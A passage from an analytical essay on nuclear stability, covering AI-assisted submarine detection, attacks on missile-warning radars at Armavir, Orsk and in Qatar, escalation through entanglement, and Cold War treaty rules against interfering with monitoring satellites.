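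General-purpose AI models do not transfer easily to sonar. *From Signals to Evidence* (Li, Zhang and Chen, 2026) explains that most audio models learn from sounds that matter to human listeners, so they respond to loud patterns and miss the weak signals that sonar depends on. The paper proposes a system that reasons from several kinds of physical evidence instead. Stefanick likewise finds that neural networks do best when combined with knowledge of ocean physics, though their performance still declines as the signal fades into the noise.

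The US Navy tested AI-powered sonar for hunting submarines during the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*).

The boldest claim comes from engineers at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, who wrote in 2025 that their AI system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%, according to the South China Morning Post. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raised the possibility that this was psychological warfare. Asia Times reports that two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, pointed out that such a system would need layers of connected sensors already in place, and probably a great deal of data on how the target submarines sound. Even if the figure were right, a fleet of ten submarines, each hunted independently, would have a 40% chance of keeping at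 least one.

### Why the defender may gain more

Stefanick's main argument is that sensors, drones and algorithms will protect missile submarines more than they endanger them. American boats patrol alone in the open ocean and rely on the size of the area an enemy would have to search. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home in bastions, as the Soviet navy did, where the defender has most of the practical advantages. It can connect seabed sensors to the shore by cable, recharge drones nearby, lay mines and use active sonar without worrying about being heard. An intruding attack submarine must stay silent far from its base.

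The longer it searches, the more likely the defender is to find it first. Suppose it would take 60 days on average to find a missile submarine, while the defender's sensors would take 20 days on average to find the intruder. The chance that the defender succeeds first is

(1/20) / (1/20 + 1/60) = 75%.

Doubling the number of sensors would raise it to about 86%. A missile submarine can also deliberately sail through a field of friendly sensors to expose anything following it.

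Decoys also make the intruder's task harder, since a defender can record one of its own submarines and play the sound under water. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 km, although nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works. Russia has also been developing a network of seabed sensors called Harmony. AI should help the defender too, because a navy can collect far more training data in its own waters than in a rival's.

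China is building on a larger scale. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a plan for five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in anti-submarine drills near Vladivostok. Graham and Singer present the network as a threat to American and allied submarines, and it would threaten any that came within range. But American missile submarines could stay out of range, and the network would also help China protect its own missile submarines.

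The defender's advantage would shrink if the other side destroyed its sensors. Stefanick cites a 2023 study from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that urges the US Navy to use jamming, decoys and drones to fight its way into the bastions. Andrew Erickson (2025) summarises an article in which Chinese naval officers call for equipment to destroy and disrupt American surveillance in space, at sea and under water. In a war, both navies might therefore attack the sensors around missile submarines before attacking the submarines.

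Stefanick is more convincing than predictions that the oceans will become transparent, at least for the next 20 years, because he considers the whole problem, from detecting one submarine to tracking a fleet. But the Pentagon reviewed his paper before publication, so it would be unlikely to reveal a secret breakthrough. His case is weakest for submarines that a rival follows from port.

How well missile submarines can hide differs between countries. American boats are the safest, and the newest Russian ones may be nearly as quiet. China's are harder to judge. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated its Jin-class missile submarines as noisier than Russia's Akula attack submarines, but newer versions seem to be quieter. Sanchez's reassuring findings apply only to fleets that can already survive.

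America's new Columbia-class submarines will serve until 2080, according to the Naval Submarine League, and forecasts that far ahead are less reliable. If AI greatly sped up research into sensors, advances that planners expect near the end of that period could arrive decades earlier. Simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest that ocean warming will shorten the range of sonar in most of the areas studied, which would make submarines harder to detect there.

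### Agreeing to hunt less

Governments could also protect missile submarines by restraining the forces that hunt them. One option is to revive Carter's idea of a sanctuary, a stretch of sea closed to foreign attack submarines, patrol aircraft and sonar ships. The country whose missile submarines used the sanctuary could check for ships and aircraft with radar and satellites, but it could find submarines only with its own underwater sensors. The countries that most need the ban, those with poor sensors, therefore could not rely on it. Accusing another country of a violation would also reveal something about what those sensors could detect. Outside inspectors would need to know where submarines had been, which both navies want to hide. Satellite counts of attack submarines in port can help estimate how many are at sea, but they cannot show that none is in the sanctuary.

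The US Navy would have other reasons to refuse a sanctuary. China's likely patrol areas include parts of the South China Sea, the East China Sea and the Yellow Sea, where its attack submarines and warships could also shelter during a war over Taiwan. Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China's undersea expansion is designed to undermine American superiority, so the Navy is unlikely to give up access to those waters. A sanctuary might also seem to endorse disputed maritime claims. The Navy would also lose the chance to tie down an enemy's fleet near the enemy's home waters, a benefit that Tritten claimed in his Naval Submarine League essay.

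A ban on trailing missile submarines would leave the seas open, but it would be even harder to check. A successful trail goes unnoticed, so the trailed submarine's owner would catch only clumsy violations. Navies would object that a crew may have to follow a contact for some time before it knows what kind of submarine it has found. They also use trailing to record how a rival's submarines sound. A narrower ban on trailing with active sonar would be much easier to enforce, because the target would hear every pulse. It would prevent open harassment, but not the quiet trailing that Fanell wanted.

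States can limit anti-submarine warfare (ASW) without a treaty. Stefanick quotes David Logan, a specialist on China's nuclear forces, who suggests that reducing the risk of nuclear use may require "limiting ASW against Chinese SSBNs and supporting capabilities". The US Navy might give up less than it seems by doing so. About half of its 50 attack submarines were in the Pacific in 2022, so sending ten after Chinese missile submarines would occupy about 40% of those submarines when the Navy also needed them to protect carriers and stop an invasion of Taiwan.

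China could not confirm that the United States was holding back, and American signals have been mixed. Recent high-level strategy documents no longer openly call for attacks on missile submarines, as they did in the 1980s. But in 2018 the American commander in the Pacific said that China's armed Jin-class submarines "must be countered". An unverified promise would therefore do little to persuade China to build fewer weapons. It could still reduce the danger in a war, because China would lose fewer missile submarines even if it had not believed the promise.

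Drones could make that restraint harder to exercise. In May 2026 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced a joint project to develop AI-enabled equipment for underwater drones, with the first deliveries due from 2027. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* warns that the project creates new escalation risks. A drone that is out of contact in a bastion may not receive an order to leave. Crewed submarines could still sink a missile submarine by mistake. To spare missile submarines reliably, the Navy would have to keep both drones and crewed submarines out of the areas where missile submarines patrol, and so lose some chances to sink attack submarines.

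## Attacks on missile-warning radars and satellites

Unlike missile submarines, most of the sensors that warn of a missile attack cannot hide. A large warning radar stays in one place for decades and is clearly visible in commercial satellite images, while a warning satellite follows a predictable orbit. An enemy may want to attack these sensors even in a conventional war, because many of them help to shoot down conventional missiles as well as warn of nuclear ones.

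### How warning systems became entangled

Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, treats a nuclear command or warning system as entangled if it also supports conventional operations ("dual use") or if conventional weapons can damage it. Many systems meet both conditions. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, use the word more broadly, to include missiles that look the same whichever warhead they carry and nuclear and conventional forces that share a base.

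During the Cold War, an attacker would generally have needed nuclear weapons to destroy an enemy's warning systems. An attacker could now use precise conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons or cyberattacks instead. The United States also cut back on spare systems after the Cold War to save money, as Acton (2019) notes in *For Better or for Worse*.

Russia's warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites. In a conventional war, the United States might therefore bomb the radars to protect its satellites. Acton calls this an "incidental attack", meaning that the harm to Russia's nuclear system is a by-product.

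### One satellite, three routes to escalation

Suppose Russia is at war with NATO and firing conventional ballistic missiles at bases in Europe. American satellites detect the launches and alert missile defences, which intercept many of the missiles. Russia then disables one of the satellites with a conventional weapon. That satellite would also have warned of Russian nuclear missiles heading for the United States.

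*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) identifies three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war. One is "misinterpreted warning", in which Washington wrongly concludes that Russia is about to use nuclear weapons. In this scenario, Russia attacks to help its conventional missiles get through in Europe, but American leaders might think it is trying to weaken the defences that protect the United States against a small nuclear attack.

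How far the loss of a satellite should alarm them depends on what they already believed. Let *p* be their earlier estimate of the chance that Russia is preparing a nuclear strike. Let *a* be the chance that Russia would hit the satellite if it were preparing one, and *b* the chance that it would do so for purely conventional reasons. After the attack, their estimate should become

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

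If *a* is 90% and *b* is 30%, an earlier estimate of 2% rises to about 6%, and one of 20% rises to about 43%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the same attack is much more dangerous late in a severe crisis than at the start of a limited war.

American leaders could also feel pressure to escalate even if they understood Russia's motive correctly. Their plans for damage limitation rely on satellites to alert missile defences and on other sensors to find mobile missiles. If Russia kept destroying these satellites and sensors, damage limitation might become impossible before the war turned nuclear. Acton calls this the closing of the "damage-limitation window".

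He later added a preface to clarify that he does not think the United States could take away Russia's or China's ability to retaliate. The danger arises because leaders might be reluctant to give up the option of limiting damage, and might not realise how poorly it would work. This is a further argument against damage limitation, since a government could escalate to preserve a capability that would save few lives.

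The third route, crisis instability, is clearer if the satellite is Russian. The United States might disable it to stop it from detecting American conventional missiles. Moscow has long feared a disarming strike and could take the loss of the satellite as the start of one. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), in a section by its Russian contributors, says that Moscow might then begin the sequence for launching its intercontinental missiles. Under standard procedures, it would probably wait to launch until its ground radars confirmed an attack or were destroyed. An American strike on those radars to protect satellites could therefore remove the last check before a launch.

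The United States is less exposed to this pressure because it is more confident that its nuclear forces would survive.

None of these routes would necessarily lead to immediate nuclear use. Acton thinks the United States would be more likely to threaten it, or to attack anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China. Russia might disperse its mobile missiles to protect them, which the United States could mistake for preparation to launch them. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, however, said the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems.

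No nuclear power has yet attacked another's warning satellites in a war, so the argument relies on military doctrine and the known uses of the equipment. Specialists disagree about whether one would. Some Chinese experts have argued for destroying American warning satellites in a conventional war, but Tong Zhao and Li Bin, the Chinese contributors to the 2017 volume, think the United States probably overestimates China's willingness to use anti-satellite weapons. The volume's Russian contributors expected warning satellites to survive a conventional war untouched, but were not certain.

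### Why espionage can look like sabotage

A country might also alarm its rival merely by spying on a warning system. Each nuclear power wants to know what its rival's forces are doing, especially in a crisis, and can find out by breaking into the computers that control them. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton 2020) distinguishes cyber espionage, which copies data without damaging the system, from a cyberattack, which corrupts the data or makes it unavailable.

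Spying on a missile-warning network and sabotaging it both start with someone finding a flaw, getting into the network and installing code. Engineers may need longer to work out what the code does than leaders have to make a decision. Even if the engineers quickly establish that it only copies data, the intruder could use the same flaw to install destructive code until the engineers find and fix that flaw.

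The stolen data could help an attacker, for instance by revealing where mobile missiles are. The owner has also learned that its defences failed, whereas a missile crew hiding from satellites under camouflage usually learns that its camouflage has failed only if an attack hits it.

Inspecting a warning system and finding no malicious code may not be reassuring, because good attack code stays hidden. Stuxnet, a computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing the plant's operators normal readings. Similar code in a warning system might show no incoming missiles during an attack. A government that fears this could mistake the failure of a worn-out component for a cyberattack.

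It could also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq when it discovered that someone had hacked into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke recalled that the government assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. In a nuclear crisis, leaders might have to act before investigators could correct such a mistake.

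### The attacks on Armavir and Orsk

In May 2024 Ukraine sent drones against two Russian sites that warn of nuclear missiles. The first, at Armavir in southern Russia, has two Voronezh-DM radars with a range of about 6,000 km. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, dates the Armavir attack to 22 May, while RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Ukrainian Drone Strike Damaged Russian Radar Station* gives 23 May.

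Satellite images confirm damage to at least one of the two radars. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) also describes social media photographs showing severe damage to both radar buildings. It adds that even limited damage can put such a fragile antenna out of action for a long time.

The second site was at Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. A Ukrainian official said on 27 May that a drone had flown 1,800 km to hit it, according to RFE/RL. Satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the Voronezh-M radar.

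Ukrainian officials said the radars monitored their forces in the south and tracked drones and missiles. Outside observers suggested that Ukraine targeted the Armavir site because it might have given Russia warning of ATACMS launches. Ukraine had recently received these American ballistic missiles, which have a range of 300 km.

The Earth's curvature limits what Armavir could have detected. The middle of Crimea is about 550 km from the site, and at that distance a radar near the ground can detect only objects above roughly 15 to 25 km. A ballistic missile can climb that high, but drones and most aircraft fly lower. According to Acton's calculations, which Liang reports, Armavir could have detected Ukrainian ballistic missiles aimed at a narrow area including Crimea, but drones and aircraft only in unlikely circumstances.

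He thought the Orsk radar was even less likely to be useful against Ukrainian weapons, because it covers the Middle East and western China. Kyiv therefore had a modest military reason to attack Armavir and hardly any to attack Orsk, unless it knew something about the radars that outsiders did not.

An American official told the Washington Post that the United States was concerned about Ukraine's strikes on two Russian missile-warning radar sites (republished by the Anchorage Daily News as *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations*, 2024). The US government raised the matter with Kyiv and said it did not believe the sites had supported Russia's war. It feared that damaging the radars could upset the nuclear balance between Russia and the United States. Carnegie Endowment's *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024) explained that the radars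 were designed to detect an American nuclear strike in time for Russia to launch its own weapons. However, both sites face south, while American land-based missiles would approach over the Arctic.

Russia's public response was limited. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated on 25 May that the United States had known about the strikes or even directed them. On 3 June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of failing to prevent the attacks. Russian forces began exercises with tactical nuclear weapons on 21 May, but this was just before the Armavir attack, and Russia had announced the exercises earlier that month.

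Russia's published policy at the time allowed it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked sites whose disruption would undermine its nuclear response. The War Zone said the attack on Armavir might meet that condition. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, so the policy evidently left its leaders free to decide that an attack was not serious enough to warrant them.

### The radar in Qatar

Iran attacked a similar sensor, the AN/FPS-132 radar in Qatar, on 28 February 2026, after the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. The American-made radar has three fixed faces and a range of about 5,000 km. Qatar bought it for about $1.1 billion, though news reports often call it an American radar. American personnel probably help to run it.

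Accounts of the strike disagree about the date and the weapon. The Aviationist (2026) wrote in April that it had happened "last month", which would mean March. But Report's *IRGC says US radar system in Qatar destroyed* (2026) shows that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had already claimed success on 28 February. Ynet, an Israeli news site, also dated the damage to that day.

The evidence points to a drone, although the Guards said they had used a missile. According to The Peninsula (2026), a Qatari newspaper, the defence ministry counted 65 missiles and 12 drones, and said its forces had shot down all but two missiles and one drone. The two missiles reached Al Udeid Air Base, and the drone "targeted an early warning radar". *Qatar Sends Identical Message to UN, UNSC Concerning Iranian Attack* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives higher totals for the attacks up to Sunday morning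 but the same account of the drone. Ynet also cites assessments that a drone was responsible, and places the radar at a separate site north of Al Udeid, so the missiles that reached the base do not explain the damage.

Satellite pictures show debris, signs of firefighting and damage to one face of the radar. Photographs that Al Jazeera published in April show burnt components and wiring. These pictures do not prove the Guards' claim to have "completely destroyed" the radar. United24 Media's *Iranian Strike Hits US Early Warning Radar in Qatar* reports that the other two faces might still have worked, depending on the damage inside. Ynet's military analyst said that the strike had not completely disabled the radar and that repairs were under way. By mid-April The Aviationist had found no official statement on the damage, so outsiders could not tell how well the radar was working.

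Iran's military reason for its attacks is much clearer than Ukraine's. Ynet reported that the damage gave Patriot and THAAD missile defences in the Gulf less time to detect and intercept Iranian missiles, although radars on American destroyers filled some of the gap. Iran also attacked smaller missile-defence radars in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates and satellite-communications terminals in Bahrain. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* argues that such strikes can do more harm than the physical damage suggests, because American forces depend on connected networks, but says the effect on those networks is unclear.

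### Attackers without nuclear weapons

The strike in Qatar is strong evidence for the first part of Acton's argument, that a state losing missiles to enemy defences will attack the sensors that guide those defences. It cannot test the rest, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. In the formula for misinterpreted warning, *p* was zero, so Washington could not have taken an attack on a radar as a sign that Iranian nuclear missiles were about to follow. The United States also did not fear losing its nuclear forces to Iran, and there was no Iranian nuclear arsenal for it to destroy before its own sensors failed.

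The Ukrainian drone attack on the Armavir radar came closer to looking like preparation for an American attack. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, but the United States, its main supporter, did, and Rogozin publicly suspected American involvement. If Russian leaders had believed him, they might have feared that the United States was using Ukraine to open a gap in their warning system. But Russia and the United States were not fighting each other, and Russian leaders could see no American attack following the drones.

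Nobody used nuclear weapons after the attacks on Armavir, Orsk and Qatar, or after Ukraine struck Russian nuclear-capable bombers in 2025. This suggests that governments do not treat every attack on a nuclear-related target as the start of a nuclear war. But three attacks on radars are too few to show that the risk is low. If each had carried a 20% chance of nuclear escalation, there would still have been a 51% chance that none escalated. Even a 63% risk per attack would have left a 5% chance of none escalating. These calculations treat the attacks as independent, although Armavir and Orsk happened within days of each other in the same war.

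Acton worries most about one nuclear power attacking another's warning system while the two are at war, and there are no examples of this. The record is reassuring about drone attacks by non-nuclear states, but it is much weaker evidence about a war between the United States and China.

### Why small networks are tempting targets

An attacker gains most from hitting a warning system when each sensor covers a large area alone. Suppose three satellites each watch a different third of the world, and an attack on any one has an 80% chance of destroying it. A single attack would then have an 80% chance of leaving a third of the world unwatched. With 30 sensors, ten watching each third, the attacker would have to destroy ten to open the same gap. Attacking each of the ten once would have only about an 11% chance of destroying them all.

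China's warning network is new and much smaller than the American one, so each sensor is likely to matter more. Outsiders know too little about the network to judge how much backup it has. The United States could have conventional military reasons to attack parts of it, since China's air-defence radars help protect both nuclear and conventional forces. China's warning satellites could also become targets if they could detect American conventional hypersonic weapons.

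The danger also depends on what China plans to do with a warning. A country that plans to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate can still do so if it loses its sensors. Acton wrote in 2019 that China appeared to be considering launching its missiles while an attack was still on its way, and thought China was more likely to adopt this policy temporarily in a crisis than to follow it every day. Under such a policy, losing a few satellites could make Beijing fear that it had to fire its missiles or lose them. Building a small warning network and relying on it could therefore make China easier to frighten.

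The American system had a similar weakness. *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (Acton, 2018) reported that the United States planned to rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack after retiring older ones. General William Shelton, then head of Air Force Space Command, said in 2014 that losing one warning satellite could end continuous monitoring of all possible launches.

### More sensors, separate sensors and different war plans

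Acton's preferred remedy is to put 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites that already serve other purposes. Each would be less capable than a dedicated warning satellite, but the system could lose many of them and still work. The United States did something similar with its AFSATCOM communications system during the Cold War. But this might give an enemy a reason to attack the host satellites, some of which could be civilian.

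Having many satellites also offers less protection against an attack that damages many of them at once. A software flaw common to all 30 sensors could expose them all, just as a shared weakness can expose a whole submarine fleet. A nuclear explosion in space could also disable many satellites. *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (Livingstone, 2026) described in September 2026 war games which found that the United States had no tested response to such an explosion.

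A government could instead build separate systems for nuclear and conventional operations. An enemy in a conventional war would then have less reason to attack the nuclear system, but an attack on it would be more alarming. In the earlier example, suppose separation cut the chance of a conventionally motivated attack on the satellite from 30% to 3%. If the satellite were then attacked, an initial 2% estimate of the chance that Russia was preparing a nuclear strike would rise to 38%, instead of 6%.

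*Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space* (2023) examines the American decision to separate nuclear from conventional missions in its next generation of military communications satellites. It points out that an enemy might attack the conventional satellites more readily, since it would no longer fear damaging the nuclear ones, and might also hit a nuclear satellite by mistake unless the United States made clear which was which. The article traces the decision to changes in how the Pentagon buys equipment and finds little sign that leaders weighed these risks.

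Separation would be harder for missile warning, because a satellite detects the heat of a launch, which does not reveal what warhead the missile carries. If the same missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, a system meant only for nuclear attacks must detect conventional launches too. China also has a reason to keep its nuclear and conventional forces together, because the fear of hitting nuclear weapons may discourage American attacks on its conventional ones.

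Threatening a nuclear response, as the United States did in 2018, might deter some attacks on satellites. Acton thinks Russia and China would doubt the threat, because destroying a satellite kills nobody, while even a limited nuclear response could lead to millions of deaths. If they attacked anyway, the US president would have to carry out the threat or lose credibility. Extra sensors would give the president more time and other ways to respond.

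Changes to war planning would cost less and could start sooner. Acton wants a senior Pentagon official to check war plans and equipment purchases for the risk of unintended escalation. He would have the president decide on any cyber operation against another country's nuclear systems, and would require planners to offer at least one alternative that avoids those systems. A rival could not see most of this restraint, but it would suffer fewer alarming attacks.

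Avoiding attacks on warning systems can also require more conventional forces. Acton suggests that a larger NATO force near the Baltic states would reduce the need to strike command and warning systems deep inside Russia while NATO waited for reinforcements. Moscow would certainly object to those troops, so NATO would be accepting more tension in peacetime to avoid more dangerous attacks in war.

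Formal agreements could help. In 2019 Acton proposed a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons at the high altitudes where the most important warning satellites operate, though he saw little chance of agreement. He has also suggested that states agree not to hack each other's nuclear systems. Nobody could verify such a promise in the usual way, but a state that broke it would risk discovery and retaliation.

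A government's allies also do not have to follow its war plans. Ukraine chose to attack Armavir and Orsk, and Washington complained afterwards. To prevent a repeat, a nuclear power would have to agree in advance with the countries it arms on which targets to avoid. It would have more leverage over the use of weapons it supplies than over drones those countries build themselves.

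## Interference with treaty monitoring

From 1972 until February 2026, at least one treaty in force obliged the United States and Russia not to interfere with the satellites that each uses to check the other's compliance with arms-control treaties. No treaty specifically protected the radars at Armavir, at Orsk and in Qatar.

### The bargain of 1972

The rule against interference first appeared in Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Each side agreed to use its own national technical means to check compliance, in a manner consistent with international law. Each also agreed not to interfere with the other's means when they were used in that way, and not to use deliberate concealment that would impede the checking. The concealment ban did not require changes to existing construction and overhaul practices, so a factory that already assembled missiles under a roof could continue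 to do so.

The ban on concealment mattered as much as the ban on interference, because a working satellite is of little use if the other side hides its missiles under nets.

To make this bargain, Moscow had to drop an old objection to spy satellites. Gleason and Riesbeck, in a paper for the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space, recount that in 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a United Nations declaration against using satellites to collect intelligence over foreign territory. From that year until 1978, the United States kept the existence of its spy satellites secret. The ABM Treaty committed the Soviets to tolerating satellites that checked treaties, but it is unclear whether they ever accepted satellites that gathered other intelligence. In 1979 a Soviet legal scholar still argued that it was unlawful for a satellite to do more than check compliance. Because the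 same camera does both jobs, Moscow still had a possible excuse for interfering.

Later treaties repeated the clause in much the same words. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, listed these treaties while the Senate was considering New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Most have since ended or never took effect.

| Treaty | Signed | What happened to it |
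|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | The United States left in 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Expired in 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Renews every five years unless one side gives notice |
| SALT II | 1979 | The US Senate never voted on it |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | The United States left in 2019 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | Russia left in 2023 |
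| START I | 1991 | Expired in December 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Has not entered into force |
| New START | 2010 | Expired in February 2026 |

### What the treaties left undefined

Neither these treaties nor their negotiating records list the sensors that count as national technical means. Gleason and Riesbeck explain that both governments wanted no list, because it would have revealed sources and methods and gone out of date as technology changed. Vagueness also discouraged cheating, because neither side could be sure what the other could see.

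Not naming the satellites that monitored the treaty also protected more of them. If a country has 20 military satellites and names five as treaty monitors, its rival may feel free to interfere with the other 15, but if it names none, the rival has to be careful with all 20. Gleason and Riesbeck conclude that, in practice, the clause came to ban interference with any of the other side's military and intelligence satellites. It plausibly covered missile-warning satellites too, since they also observe missile tests.

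The treaties did not define "interference". Destroying a satellite clearly qualifies, but the text doesn't settle whether the word also covers shining a weak laser at a satellite, jamming its radio link for ten minutes, or running a powerful radar that accidentally spoils its pictures.

The two governments took such questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum that the ABM Treaty created. An American commentary published with the text of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* claims that whenever Washington complained about compliance with the 1972 agreements, the Soviets either stopped the activity or supplied information that eased American concerns. The US government wrote this account of its own diplomacy in the late 1970s, and later disputes went less smoothly.

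### Encrypted missile tests

Foreign listening stations can use telemetry, the radio data a missile sends during a test flight, to estimate how much the missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union was encrypting some of this data.

SALT II let each side encrypt telemetry except where doing so impeded verification of the treaty. The exception mattered because the treaty allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile. An existing missile would count as new if certain features, including its launch weight and the weight it could carry, changed by more than 5%. An analyst who could estimate those weights only to within 10% could not tell whether a change exceeded the 5% threshold.

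Both sides accepted that the Soviets used encryption, but they disagreed over whether it impeded verification. Soviet officials asked the Americans which data they were missing. The Americans would not answer, because a precise reply would have revealed which signals they could intercept and read. They therefore could not prove that encryption impeded verification without damaging the intelligence they were trying to protect.

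The Reagan administration declared the Soviet encryption a violation. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Reagan cited it in 1986 as one of his reasons for abandoning SALT II. He also accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit on missiles and bombers and of developing a second new missile, the SS-25. The Soviets maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted update of an older missile, and their encryption made this claim harder to check.

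The United States and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over telemetry encryption in START I, which banned almost all such encryption and required each side to hand over recordings of the telemetry from its test flights. Inspectors no longer had to judge whether encryption had impeded verification. New START was looser and required the two sides to exchange telemetry on up to five test flights a year.

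### Camouflage

The United States complained in 1974 that the Soviets were hiding more of their missile programmes. The State Department concluded in a report in early 1978 that the concealment had stopped increasing by 1975. In 1977 American satellites photographed a large net over a missile launcher at a Soviet test site. The two governments disagreed about whether the treaty covered the net.

The Soviets also complained that the shelters American crews put up over Minuteman missile silos while working on them hid the silos from Soviet satellites. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, but in 1977 it cut their size by almost half. SALT II then banned silo shelters that impeded verification.

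These disputes were fairly easy to settle because both sides could see the object in question and its owner could change it with little effort. Critics in Washington were not satisfied. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* reviewed the allegations in the State Department report and warned that Congress would be much less likely to approve a treaty that the Soviets could evade even in part.

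### Lasers

A laser can dazzle a satellite's camera by flooding it with light for a few seconds, or blind it permanently by damaging its detector. In 1975 American satellites recorded intense infrared light from the Soviet Union, and press reports suggested that the Soviets were testing a laser weapon. American analysts traced the light to fires along broken natural-gas pipelines. The State Department reported that the fires had not reduced American monitoring.

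In the best-known later case, a Chinese laser illuminated an American spy satellite. Donald Kerr, the head of the American agency that runs these satellites, confirmed this in 2006 and said it had not materially affected the satellite's ability to collect information. The public record does not show whether China meant to dazzle the satellite, measure its distance or send a warning. The United States and China had no treaty in force that contained the non-interference clause, so there was no commission to take the matter to.

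Russia has been more open about its intentions. In 2019 its chief of the general staff said that a laser called Peresvet was protecting the movements of mobile nuclear missiles, and in 2022 a deputy prime minister said it could blind satellites up to 1,500 km above the Earth. Dazzling an American satellite to hide these missiles while New START was in force would have raised the question of whether Russia had breached the treaty's non-interference clause, even if it aimed to protect its second strike. No American government has publicly named a satellite that Peresvet dazzled.

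### Jamming

In late 2018 Norway said it had traced interference with satellite navigation in its far north to Russia's Kola Peninsula, and Russia denied responsibility. Norway's evidence pointed to jamming, which means drowning out a radio signal with a stronger one. Gleason and Riesbeck note that navigation satellites might count as treaty monitors because they also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions. But this kind of jamming overwhelms receivers on the ground or in aircraft and leaves those sensors working, so the evidence did not show interference with treaty monitoring.

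Interference can also be accidental. Since 2018, outside researchers have found stripes in images from European radar satellites, caused by ground-based military radars that use similar frequencies. The radars' operators were presumably looking for aircraft and missiles. A ban on all such interference would be impossible to obey, and enforcing a ban on only deliberate interference would require proof of intent.

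In 2021, General David Thompson of the US Space Force said that China and Russia were attacking American satellites every day with lasers, jammers and cyber operations. He didn't say which satellites, or whether any of them monitored treaties. This fits the American practice, described by Gleason and Riesbeck, of generally not publicly attributing interference with its satellites, partly because an accusation could reveal what the satellites can detect.

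That practice makes it hard to judge how well the rule has been followed. If the victims of interference seldom report it, the public record will show few cases, however often it happens.

### Why the rule lasted

Both superpowers had the means to destroy each other's satellites, but neither is known to have done so. The Soviet Union tested an orbiting anti-satellite weapon from 1968, paused in the early 1970s during the SALT negotiations, and resumed in 1976. The United States kept nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on a Pacific island until the mid-1970s, and in 1985 an American fighter shot down an American satellite. Photographic satellites flew low enough for such weapons to reach.

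Lack of means may explain more about dazzling and jamming, which took longer to develop. They were also harder to use without knowing exactly how the other side's cameras and radio links worked.

Both governments relied on satellites for warning and ordinary intelligence as well as for monitoring treaties, so both stood to lose from interference. The United States probably needed them more, because the Soviet Union was a closed country, while the Soviets could learn a good deal from American newspapers and budget hearings. But the Soviets wanted treaties that recognised them as an equal, and the United States would not have signed those treaties without a way to check compliance.

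Reciprocity turned this dependence into restraint. Suppose that interfering is worth *g* a year to a state and that suffering interference costs it *c* a year. Let δ be the chance that the rivalry continues in its present form for another year, and *d* the chance that the victim notices the interference in any given year. If a victim who notices retaliates in kind from then on, restraint is the better choice as long as

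*g* < δ*dc* / (1 − δ + δ*d*).

With δ at 0.9 and certain detection, a state does better to refrain from interference unless the benefit exceeds 90% of the harm it would suffer from interference in return. If the victim has only a 10% chance of noticing each year, the threshold falls to about 47%. The threat of retaliation therefore protects satellites well against being shot down, which is nearly impossible to hide, but less well against a brief laser flash that the owner might mistake for a fault.

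Reciprocity and dependence are therefore better explanations than lack of means for why neither side destroyed the other's satellites. But both sides would have had much the same reasons for restraint without Article XII, so it is hard to say how much the clause added. Gleason and Riesbeck think it made military commanders slower to act, because their lawyers would raise treaty compliance before any operation against a satellite. The treaties also gave the two governments a place to complain before they retaliated.

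The superpowers never managed to extend the rule to the weapons themselves. In a later paper on verifying arms control in space, Gleason describes their 1978 and 1979 talks on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon because it had a robotic arm and could bring objects back from orbit. The Americans refused, and wanted to restrict only purpose-built weapons. The negotiators also considered forbidding either country to touch the other's satellites or change their orbits. The Americans broke off the talks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

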